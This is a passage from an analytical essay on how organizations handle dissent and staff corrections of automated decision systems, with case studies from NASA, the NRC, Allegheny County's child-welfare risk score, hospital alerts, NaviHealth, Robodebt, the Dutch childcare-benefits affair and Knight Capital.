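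A July 2021 message from the embassy in Kabul had a less clear effect. In it, twenty-three officials warned that Afghanistan's government could collapse quickly and urged a faster evacuation. Evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States began later that month, but the administration had already been planning them.

The subjects of these messages help explain the poor record. Many challenged a policy the president had publicly committed to, and often the dispute was about values or strategy, which a sample of files can't settle. The NRC's objectors more often raised technical questions that a panel could investigate. The payslip fault is also a technical question, so the Dissent Channel's record probably understates the reviewer's chances.

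### Columbia and the changes at NASA

NASA's engineers had no such procedure when they wanted images of the space shuttle Columbia's wing in January 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August report identified three separate requests. The team assessing the damage sent its request through engineering managers, outside the mission's chain of command. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, checked with other managers to find out who needed the images. She found no formal requirement for them and ended the effort to get them from the Defense Department, without consulting the team that wanted them. Rodney Rocha, a leader of the damage assessment team, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but never sent it.

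A right to an answer would have forced Ham and the engineers to deal with each other directly. She could still have refused, so the board also recommended an independent authority over technical requirements, funded independently of the shuttle program. The program's managers had been responsible for safety as well as cost and schedule, and could waive their own technical rules.

NASA eventually appointed technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who report outside the projects they oversee. A project manager can't waive a requirement without the agreement of the authority responsible for it. This is close to a veto, though the manager can take a disagreement up both chains of command, as far as NASA's administrator.

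NASA also adopted a formal dissent process. A team member can support a decision, disagree but accept it, or disagree and ask for a review. If she asks for a review, the two sides set out the facts, their positions and their recommendations, ideally in a joint document, and take them to the next level of management. She can appeal the result, again as far as the administrator. In an emergency, they can do this orally and write it down afterwards.

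NASA's leaders could still overrule dissent. Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because of the risk from foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men did not appeal, and the crew returned safely. One safe flight doesn't prove Griffin right, but unlike Ham, he knew who disagreed with him and why. There is little evidence on how often the process changes decisions. When Harrison compared the NRC with other organizations, NASA was measuring its dissent process only through staff survey questions.

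### A veto over one's own forces

Coalition air operations include a true veto. Each country that contributes aircraft can place an officer, known as a red card holder, in the operations center. The officer checks proposed strikes against the country's own laws, rules of engagement and policy, and can bar that country's forces from taking part. The coalition's commander can't overrule the refusal.

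But the commander can give the target to another country's aircraft. The veto therefore protects a country from taking part in a strike it considers unlawful, but may not protect the people on the ground. This limit also means that a mistaken refusal does little harm, because the rest of the coalition can carry on.

The value of a red card, the right to refuse a mission, depends on the information its holder has. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives stored there blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands had a red card holder who could have refused the mission. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that the country had relied too heavily on its partners' intelligence.

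A benefits agency with ten regional offices could let each one refuse to use the payslip program on its own claims. One office's mistaken refusal would then affect only about a tenth of claimants. If the office was right to refuse, the other nine would still be using a faulty program, so the agency would need to check the archive after any refusal.

### Can an organization assign someone to disagree?

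Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal whatever they privately think. This seems to get around the fear of speaking up, because disagreeing is part of the job.

In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues had people discuss a problem with someone who disagreed, either sincerely or because the experimenters had assigned that person the role of devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to find more and better solutions. A devil's advocate tended to make them think of more arguments for the view they already held. Sincere dissent did better even when the devil's advocate really believed the assigned position, which suggests that knowing the role was assigned was enough to weaken the effect of the dissent.

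The experiments measured the thoughts and solutions people produced in short laboratory discussions, so they can't show how often either kind of dissent would prevent a bad decision at work. An assigned critic may still be better than none, particularly if the job includes looking for evidence. But the agency would probably learn more from the reviewer who found the fault than from a manager assigned to criticize the program for an hour.

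### Do these rights paralyze an organization?

One objection to dissent and veto rights is that they let a few people hold up everyone else's work, and vetoes have done this. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Under King Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws.

Those members could veto anything, for any reason, including a bribe. A red card holder has to apply national rules and can withdraw only one country's forces. An organization can limit a veto further by making it lapse after a few days unless a more senior body confirms it.

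Dissent rights carry less risk of paralysis. Staff invoke the NRC's two procedures about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days. If ten decisions out of 2,000 a year were each delayed that long, the average delay would be about 0.3 business days, though a company waiting for one of those ten would wait almost three months longer.

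The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended that the NRC continue to match its response to an objection's importance for safety. In March 2026 the agency introduced a screening tool that ranks objections by that importance. It now aims to complete non-concurrences in 11 to 15 business days and differing professional opinions in 11 to 21. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days. Reviewers will work on an objection full-time instead of alongside other duties, and won't re-examine issues that the agency has already addressed. Mike King, the NRC's head of operations, told Nuclear News that the reviews would be just as thorough.

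Two trials are too few to show whether quick reviews catch as many errors as slower ones. The screening is also risky because it ranks an objection before anyone has fully investigated it. NASA's managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and would probably have ranked the engineers' concern about Columbia as minor. Someone outside the responsible office should do the ranking, and the objector should be able to challenge it.

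### Does recorded dissent become a ritual?

The opposite worry is that managers record an objection and then do what they already intended. There is some evidence for this at the NRC. The Inspector General's auditors found that some officials who signed disputed documents thought the process had succeeded if somebody had just raised a different view, while some objectors thought management also had to consider it. Harrison's interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to be heard.

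An overruled objection doesn't help the cleaner whose benefits stop this month, but it can still be useful. Later investigators can learn from it what the decision-maker knew, and the next person who notices the problem has somewhere to start. A director who has to sign a written answer may also read the memo more carefully.

The agency could make it harder to treat objections as a formality by requiring whoever rejects one to state what evidence would change their mind and when they will look for it. The director might write that she expects no more than two misread wages in a random sample of 200 payslips, and that staff will check by the end of the month. If they found ten, the agency would have to reopen the decision without waiting for the reviewer to object again.

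## Does correcting single cases change the automated system?

Formal objections are rare even at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where staff have a right to make them. People who disagree with an automated system override it far more often than they formally object. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared.

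Like the payslip reviewer's forty corrections, these overrides left the rule in place. If a rule gets 200 cases a week wrong and staff catch nine in ten, they will correct 180 cases every week, and more than 1,000 people a year will still get a wrong decision. Good overrides can also hide the fault, because managers who look only at final decisions will see 20 errors a week instead of 200 and may conclude that the rule works fairly well.

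### Child-welfare workers and a faulty risk score

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a risk score from 1 to 20. A statistical model calculates the score from public records by estimating how likely it is that a child will be placed outside the home or that someone will report the family again. If the score for placement outside the home is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

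Some of the scores were wrong because faulty database queries returned zeros for certain facts about a family, including parts of its history with child welfare. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers did. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

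The workers clearly used the tool. The overall share of calls they sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose correct score made investigation the default. They also went against the score more often when it was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. They sent 66% of all the calls that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those that it flagged by mistake.

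The investigators' findings support the workers' judgment. In the same 11-to-15 band, more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

These results don't show that anyone noticed the fault. The workers had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still contained the missing history. A worker who judged each call on that evidence would have investigated a high-risk family regardless of the score, without suspecting the database, and so would have had no fault to report.

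Somebody eventually found the error, and the county fixed it and was open about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't say who found it, and they don't credit the overrides. They suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, though this might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. A regular list of calls that workers had investigated despite a low score might also have exposed the zeros, if someone had compared the model's inputs with the records.

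### How reliably do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The county's workers had unusual advantages, since they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed and had a separate source of information. Even so, they did much less to correct scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to act on a mistaken recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it among pilots in highly automated cockpits. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make it worse, while having to answer to others for a decision seems to reduce it.

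Governments nevertheless rely heavily on people to catch these errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Green found that the documents rarely cited evidence that human oversight works, and that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

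The Allegheny study is evidence against the strongest version of this view, since trained people with good information offset many errors. But it covers one tool in one county, and workers still investigated most of the calls the tool had flagged by mistake. An organization that relies on overrides as its main safeguard should at least test its own staff with planted errors.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment about a particular decision, which is when overrides happen. He would rather regulate the whole system. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve that justification. This could stop an agency from adopting a bad system. It would do less about a fault that appears after approval, as the zeros in Allegheny County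 did, unless staff also had a way to get the system changed.

### Is a small adjustment real influence?

People can also trust an algorithm too little, especially after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which people were paid for accurate forecasts and could use either their own or an algorithm's. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. They also performed better because they made more use of a good but imperfect tool. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes participants could make.

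That helps a manager whose staff reject a good system, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants staff to improve a bad one. The participants changed individual forecasts and left the algorithm as it was. If a very small adjustment wins people's acceptance, an organization could offer one and get fewer complaints without giving staff any say over the algorithm.

In Allegheny County, some displayed placement scores were more than 12 points too low. Letting workers adjust these scores by one point would still have left them more than 11 points too low, and workers who felt some control over the scores might have questioned them less.

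Under the tracking condition, staff have real influence on the system only if different adjustments would have changed how it treated the next case.

### How angry comments repaired hospital alerts

Hospital software shows clinicians alerts, such as a warning that a patient on a certain drug needs a blood test. Clinicians who override an alert can often type a reason. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, these comments were meant for audits, until a student researcher reviewing overrides happened to notice how frustrated some clinicians sounded.

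In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) examined whether the comments could reveal broken rules. They took all the alerts of one type that clinicians saw between May 2015 and March 2017. These came from 282 rules, 120 of which had at least ten comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer assessed the findings, and the two settled any disagreements together.

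They classified 62 rules as broken, meaning that an alert had appeared at least once contrary to the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for something important in a patient's chart. Together these 75 rules were more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

The comments often pointed to the cause as well:

- One alert warned that patients on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Clinicians objected that the test was there and the result was normal. The rule misfired when the potassium field contained a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After the team that maintains the rules corrected it, the alert fell from 977 appearances a week to 474.
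- Another recommended a beta blocker for heart patients who were already taking one called carvedilol. "You are stupid," one clinician typed. The software listed carvedilol under a separate class of drugs that the rule didn't include.
- A third asked for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine, including those who only used it as eye drops and didn't need the tests. The team added an exception for eye drops.

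Partners now emails the maintenance team every override comment from the previous 24 hours, with the angry ones highlighted. The volume is manageable because the 120 rules drew about 55 comments a day (36,369 in 660 days), averaging 25 characters each.

This is a strong example of staff corrections leading to system changes, but a rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so some of the 62 may have worked well nearly all the time. Aaron and colleagues describe three repairs in detail but report a measured drop in alerts for only one, and they did not study whether patients fared better.

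The method also misses rules that fail silently, because nobody can override or complain about an alert that never appears. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that this kind of failure was particularly hard to detect. Partners therefore also monitors how often each rule produces alerts, and any changes to the rules or the medical codes they use.

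### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, managed rehabilitation care for private Medicare plans covering more than 15 million older and disabled Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with six million others in a database to predict how long the patient would need to stay in a nursing home. Case managers ran the algorithm and gathered the medical records, and they could recommend a longer stay. A physician working for NaviHealth made the final decision.

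In a series for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported from internal documents that NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. The company calculated this across all of a case manager's patients. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 1% target allowed them no more than 101. A case manager who got one patient five extra days would need the others to leave a total of four days early. In 2023, patients who went home early or back to the hospital counted toward the total, which gave case managers some slack.

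Former case managers said that missing the target could get them disciplined or fired. One of them, Amber Lynch, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this target, and for late paperwork.

UnitedHealth replied that NaviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It said that medical directors made adverse decisions based on Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson described the 1% target as one of several performance measures and said the company did not apply it to any individual patient's care.

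Both sides agree that the target existed but disagree about what it did. The accounts of pressure come from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. Still, a target like this gives staff a reason not to override the algorithm, even if nobody enforces it harshly. It also removes evidence of the algorithm's errors, because if case managers keep stays within 1% of the prediction, the prediction will look accurate to within 1% no matter how many patients needed longer.

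In 2021 employees complained internally that a physician kept overruling their recommendations for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager later told STAT that the company had not known about the complaints.

Patients could appeal to an outside contractor, which could override the company's decision. But one former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so NaviHealth could start another review. This nearly always ended in another denial, and the patient gained three or four days. The company said repeated denials could happen because something that had kept the patient from going home was no longer a problem, or because the company disagreed with the contractor.

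NaviHealth did relax a different set of rules in November 2023. Those rules had barred front-line clinicians from approving rehabilitation for certain groups, such as most permanent nursing-home residents, and had sent the requests to physicians instead. The company credited an internal review, but federal scrutiny was also increasing and new Medicare rules were about to take effect, so it is hard to know whether the staff's objections played any part.

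### Where the lawsuit stands

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose rehabilitation coverage ended after about 19 days, sued UnitedHealth with other plaintiffs in November 2023. People often repeat the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that this figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that the lawsuit says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. That would be worrying, but it wouldn't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

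The judge let some claims proceed but held that federal Medicare law barred several others, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The remaining claims allege that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own coverage documents. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

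The plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for their plans because the company replaced the review it had promised with an algorithm. In August 2026 they opposed UnitedHealth's request to add a new defense (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives them until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients. The case won't be ready for trial until about December 2027.

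### What turns overrides into system change

An override can lead to a better rule only if someone records the reason for it; counting reactions isn't enough. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the 120 hospital rules by how often clinicians commented on their alerts, only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so expected in a random selection. When they ranked the rules by the share of comments containing angry words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault.

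Asking staff for reasons doesn't guarantee useful ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them. The most common choice from the menu, "physician approved override", showed who approved the override but not why. Staff typed their own reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Staff may reasonably put little effort into giving reasons if they think nobody reads them.

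Someone also has to read the reasons together, because each worker may see too few cases to notice a pattern. If a fault affects one case in 200, and twenty workers each handle 100 cases a month, each worker will meet it about once every two months. A colleague who reads all their reasons will see about ten similar ones every month. Yet *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports that other users often can't see the reasons clinicians give. Organizations with too many comments to read may be able to summarize them with a language model, an approach that *Why do users override alerts?* explores for hospital alerts.

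Whoever reads the comments needs the power to change the rule, or quick access to someone who has it. The Boston comments went to the team that maintained the alerts, so the team could respond to a complaint about potassium by adding a new line of logic.

Even when these three conditions are met, the system may not change if managers treat every override as a mistake by staff. NaviHealth's case managers documented their recommendations, supervisors tracked how far patients' stays departed from the algorithm's predictions, and executives could have changed how the company used the algorithm. But the former employees said supervisors took a large gap as a sign that the case manager needed correcting.

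Staff are sometimes wrong, so the organization has to check a sample of the cases in which they overrode the system. Allegheny County's investigations provided such a check, because they showed whether the families that workers were worried about needed services. But they covered only the calls that workers sent on for investigation. To learn about the others, the county would have to follow up some of the families it had decided not to investigate.

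The same people should check whether a repair worked. Correcting the potassium rule halved its alerts, but adding the exception for eye drops did not significantly reduce the cyclosporine alerts. That may only be because few patients used the drops. The next month's comments would help show whether the exception worked, since clinicians would probably still be complaining about eye drops if it had failed.

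## Why did staff warnings fail to stop automated systems in government and finance?

At Partners HealthCare, complaints about a broken alert reached people who could rewrite the rule within a day. Other organizations have handled far more serious warnings much worse. Five years after government lawyers first doubted that an Australian scheme was legal, it was still billing people for benefits they had been entitled to. The Dutch tax authority took more than two years to accept what its own legal coordinator had told it about a fraud investigation. At the American stockbroker Knight Capital, nobody acted on automated warnings that began about an hour and a half before a disaster.

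### How Robodebt created false debts

The Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt was set up to recover overpaid benefits. Those benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a year. The scheme divided that amount evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all, and then loses her job. She claims $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The program averages her income over all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 for each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the program calculates that she was overpaid $450 each time she claimed. Over 13 fortnights that comes to $5,850, and a 10% penalty raises her bill to $6,435,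 although she owes nothing.

She could contest the bill with payslips, but the first reviews went back about five years, and the government's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Anyone who didn't reply got the averaged figure. The Royal Commission into the scheme described these rules in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Before Robodebt, staff had checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand. The new scheme initially planned 866,857 reviews covering three years, or about 14 times as many for each year.

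According to *Accountability and justice*, the scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million.

### How the legal advice disappeared

The Department of Human Services ran the payments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy behind them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* describes the Royal Commission's findings on who told whom.

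In June 2014, staff at Human Services proposed averaging and wrote that legislation was no barrier. They had misread a section that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. Their department's analysis that year showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. When Social Services heard about the idea, its in-house lawyers advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. LSJ reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice on at the time.

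An official at Social Services strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, against the plan, and in January 2015 her department sent Human Services a list of its concerns. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, forwarded the list to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". One of them sent back an answer that a third official had drafted. Withnell and both of those officials later accepted that the answer was not a sensible response to the legal advice. Withnell's next draft for the minister no longer mentioned averaging or the need for new legislation.

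Social Services managed to get the lawyers' warning that the scheme would need a change in the law back into the document that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, signed on February 20. But officials took the warning out before the proposal went to a Cabinet committee. By early March, the proposal stated that no legislation was necessary and that the department would assess income the same way as before. It didn't mention averaging. The committee approved it on March 25.

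The Royal Commission held that Morrison should have asked why the legal position had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials, but it didn't refer him for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

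### What frontline staff heard back

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, worried that the process couldn't gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and she later raised it with her assistant director and director. The department launched the full online version that September.

By January 2017 the scheme was widely reported in the news. Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote to her directly to object. The Royal Commission found that Campbell's assurance was false and that she failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

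Another employee, quoted in The QLDR's *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, said that whenever staff raised concerns, "we were told the system was working as intended." That may have been true, because the program was averaging people's incomes as its designers meant it to. But the staff were objecting to the design, so confirming that the software followed it did not address their concerns.

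Taylor's concern got through the first three of the six necessary steps. She noticed the fault, told people about it and eventually reached the head of the department. The concern failed at the fourth step because nobody with authority considered it on its merits.

### Why the scheme lasted until 2019

Several people outside Taylor's chain of command also had a chance to stop the scheme. In January 2017 an acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to drop the request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, might learn that it was unlawful. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then sent it with a false claim that Human Services had since adjusted the process. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman gave weight to the department's assurance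 that the scheme was lawful, and both departments kept citing the report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

In March 2017 a tribunal ruled in one person's case that averaging was unlawful. Human Services neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so the ruling, like the payslip reviewer's corrections, was an override that left the rule in place for everyone else.

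The following year Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, helped get an outside legal opinion from Clayton Utz. The draft arrived in August 2018. Lumley asked about it in September, prepared a folder of all the legal advice on the scheme, and asked again in December. Her department paid the firm but never had the opinion finalized, and the department's head said she didn't learn of it until November 2019, as Lawyers Weekly reports.

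Litigation finally forced the government to act. Two women challenged their debts in court in 2019, so the government had to find out whether it could defend the debts. The Solicitor-General advised in September that it could not lawfully rely on averaging in this way. Human Services, by then renamed Services Australia, took five weeks to tell its minister. On November 19, more than four years after the first debts were raised, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. It closed the scheme in June 2020.

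The Royal Commission recommended that departments either finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Under that rule, the department would have had to finalize the Clayton Utz draft or record its reasons for not doing so by mid-November 2018, a year before averaging stopped. The Commission also recommended that managers review and respond to feedback from frontline staff. This would have helped Taylor only if the manager reviewing her feedback had been free to question averaging itself, on which the scheme's promised savings depended.

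### A Dutch memo that reached managers in a day

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits. Over several years it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or reclaimed large sums from them over small errors, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In one investigation, code-named CAF-11 Hawaï, the authority looked into a childminding agency and the parents who used it, and stopped the parents' benefits.

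Late in 2016 a manager asked Sandra Palmen, the benefits division's new legal coordinator, to look at the case. On March 8, 2017, the country's highest administrative court ruled for one of the parents. Palmen wrote a memo two days later. According to the trade publication Nextens, the memo described objections left unanswered for more than two years and benefits the authority had stopped on the wrong legal grounds. She advised the division to accept the complaint about the case as justified and to compensate the parents.

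PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned, traces what happened to the memo next. Palmen sent it to a member of the management team on March 13. A second member called it important and said it should go to the director, but wanted one sentence changed. Palmen had written that she would have advised against the appeal the authority had just lost. The new version said that a different choice could or should have been made. The team discussed the memo the next day at an away-day.

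The channel had worked quickly up to this point. The managers then set up one group to review the division's procedures, which took until June 2018 to finish new process charts, and another to negotiate with a lawyer who represented some of the parents. Palmen had proposed a settlement, but the division insisted that parents first hand over evidence for their claims, although the lawyer argued that demands for evidence had caused many of the problems. The talks broke down that summer. The warning failed mainly at the fifth step, because the managers chose an action that still required parents to provide evidence before they could get their money.

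The memo had no date, author or addressee, and nobody sent it to the secretary who filed the managers' papers, because they had discussed it at an away-day. Auditors searched the authority's network drive in 2018, but only by file and folder name, and missed it. In June 2019 the responsible minister, Menno Snel, asked whether anyone had expressed doubts earlier, and Palmen sent the memo again. Officials mentioned it in a draft factsheet, then replaced that factsheet with one on another subject. PwC found no clear explanation for this. Some interviewees said that officials had noted that week that the memo never reached the ministry's top ranks, which was probably why later factsheets left it out.

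Parliament received part of the memo in October 2020 and all of it that December. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the government called Palmen's advice a very apt analysis of the problems in the case.

In the Dutch affair, Palmen's memo is good evidence of how managers treat a legal warning, but weaker evidence about automation than Robodebt is, because people carried out the CAF-11 investigation. It began with reports from a municipal health service that supposedly contained signs of fraud, so a fairer risk score wouldn't have helped these parents. People often describe the affair as a scandal about an algorithm, and the tax authority did use one to score applications for risk and send the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the algorithm's use of nationality was unlawful.

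### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong on August 1, 2012.

In the days before, a technician had installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. Knight had also moved the step that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had never retested the function, so once Power Peg started, it would keep trading.

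At about 8:01 a.m., as early orders began to pass through the router, another of Knight's systems began emailing a group of staff. By the time the market opened at 9:30, it had sent 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so this warning failed at the first step because nobody noticed it.

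Within moments of the opening, senior staff did notice huge positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, and they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Knight had no procedure for stopping the router if it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those too.

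In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, if disconnecting the router had cost $5 million in lost business, Knight would have broken even by preventing another 30 seconds of trading.

Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

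### What market rules require

The main US rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight failed. Since 2011, it has required brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule in several ways, and that a firm in its position needed to give technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect.

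An automatic limit works even if no one notices a problem or dares to report it. The account where Knight's positions built up had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at the average rate it would have passed $2 million within the first second.

Since 2018, the European Union has also required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately in an emergency. This manual stop and preset limits complement each other, because the limits catch only errors that somebody anticipated, and the stop works only if somebody decides to use it.

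### Different failures need different remedies

Knight needed someone to read the emails and a rule for when to shut the system down. Better protection for staff who speak up would have made no difference, because the firm was about to lose its own money and nobody there had any reason to ignore the emails.

In Australia, the people who understood the problem with Robodebt had no power to change the scheme, and many of those with that power had reasons not to look closely. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission concluded that Wilson refrained from asking how the scheme could work without averaging because Human Services resisted advice and the minister wanted the proposal to go ahead. In terms of the tracking condition, the scheme responded to the budget and hardly at all to what its staff knew about people's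 incomes. More memos to the same managers would probably have achieved little. The warnings needed to reach somebody who would lose nothing if the scheme stopped, as they did when the cases went to court.

The Dutch managers fall in between, because they read Palmen's memo and acted on part of it. Accepting all of it would have meant admitting that the authority had treated these parents unlawfully and paying them without the usual evidence. There is also no sign that anyone took the memo to the ministry's leaders in 2017.

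### Were the warnings as clear as they look now?

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a 19th-century war between British and Gurkha forces. He told some of them a particular outcome, and they rated it as more likely, given the earlier facts, than people who weren't told any outcome. This hindsight bias affects anyone who reads about an ignored warning, including the people who write official reports.

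Hindsight may have influenced the testimony on Robodebt. A former director at Social Services told the Royal Commission that the 2014 legal advice was "black and white", according to SBS. The advice said only that averaging "may not" be consistent with the law. Lawyers often hedge when they are fairly sure, so the director may have read the advice correctly at the time. But by the time of the hearing, everyone knew the lawyers had been right.

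Inquiries also start from disasters, so they examine a biased sample of warnings. If a department's lawyers raise 100 doubts about new schemes and five prove correct, an inquiry is likely to examine one of the five. The Royal Commission studied a single scheme, so its findings can't show how often similar doubts proved unfounded. PwC traced a single memo and doesn't report how many other critical memos the Dutch managers received or how many were mistaken. In 2017 those managers still believed there were signs of fraud among the parents, and the court ruling that prompted Palmen's memo departed from earlier rulings.

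The SEC's order on Knight doesn't give the number of automated emails of this kind that staff received on an ordinary day, and that number matters more here than in the other cases. If such emails were rare, the staff were careless. If they got a hundred every morning and all were harmless, ignoring them was a reasonable habit, and the mistake was to send real errors the same way.

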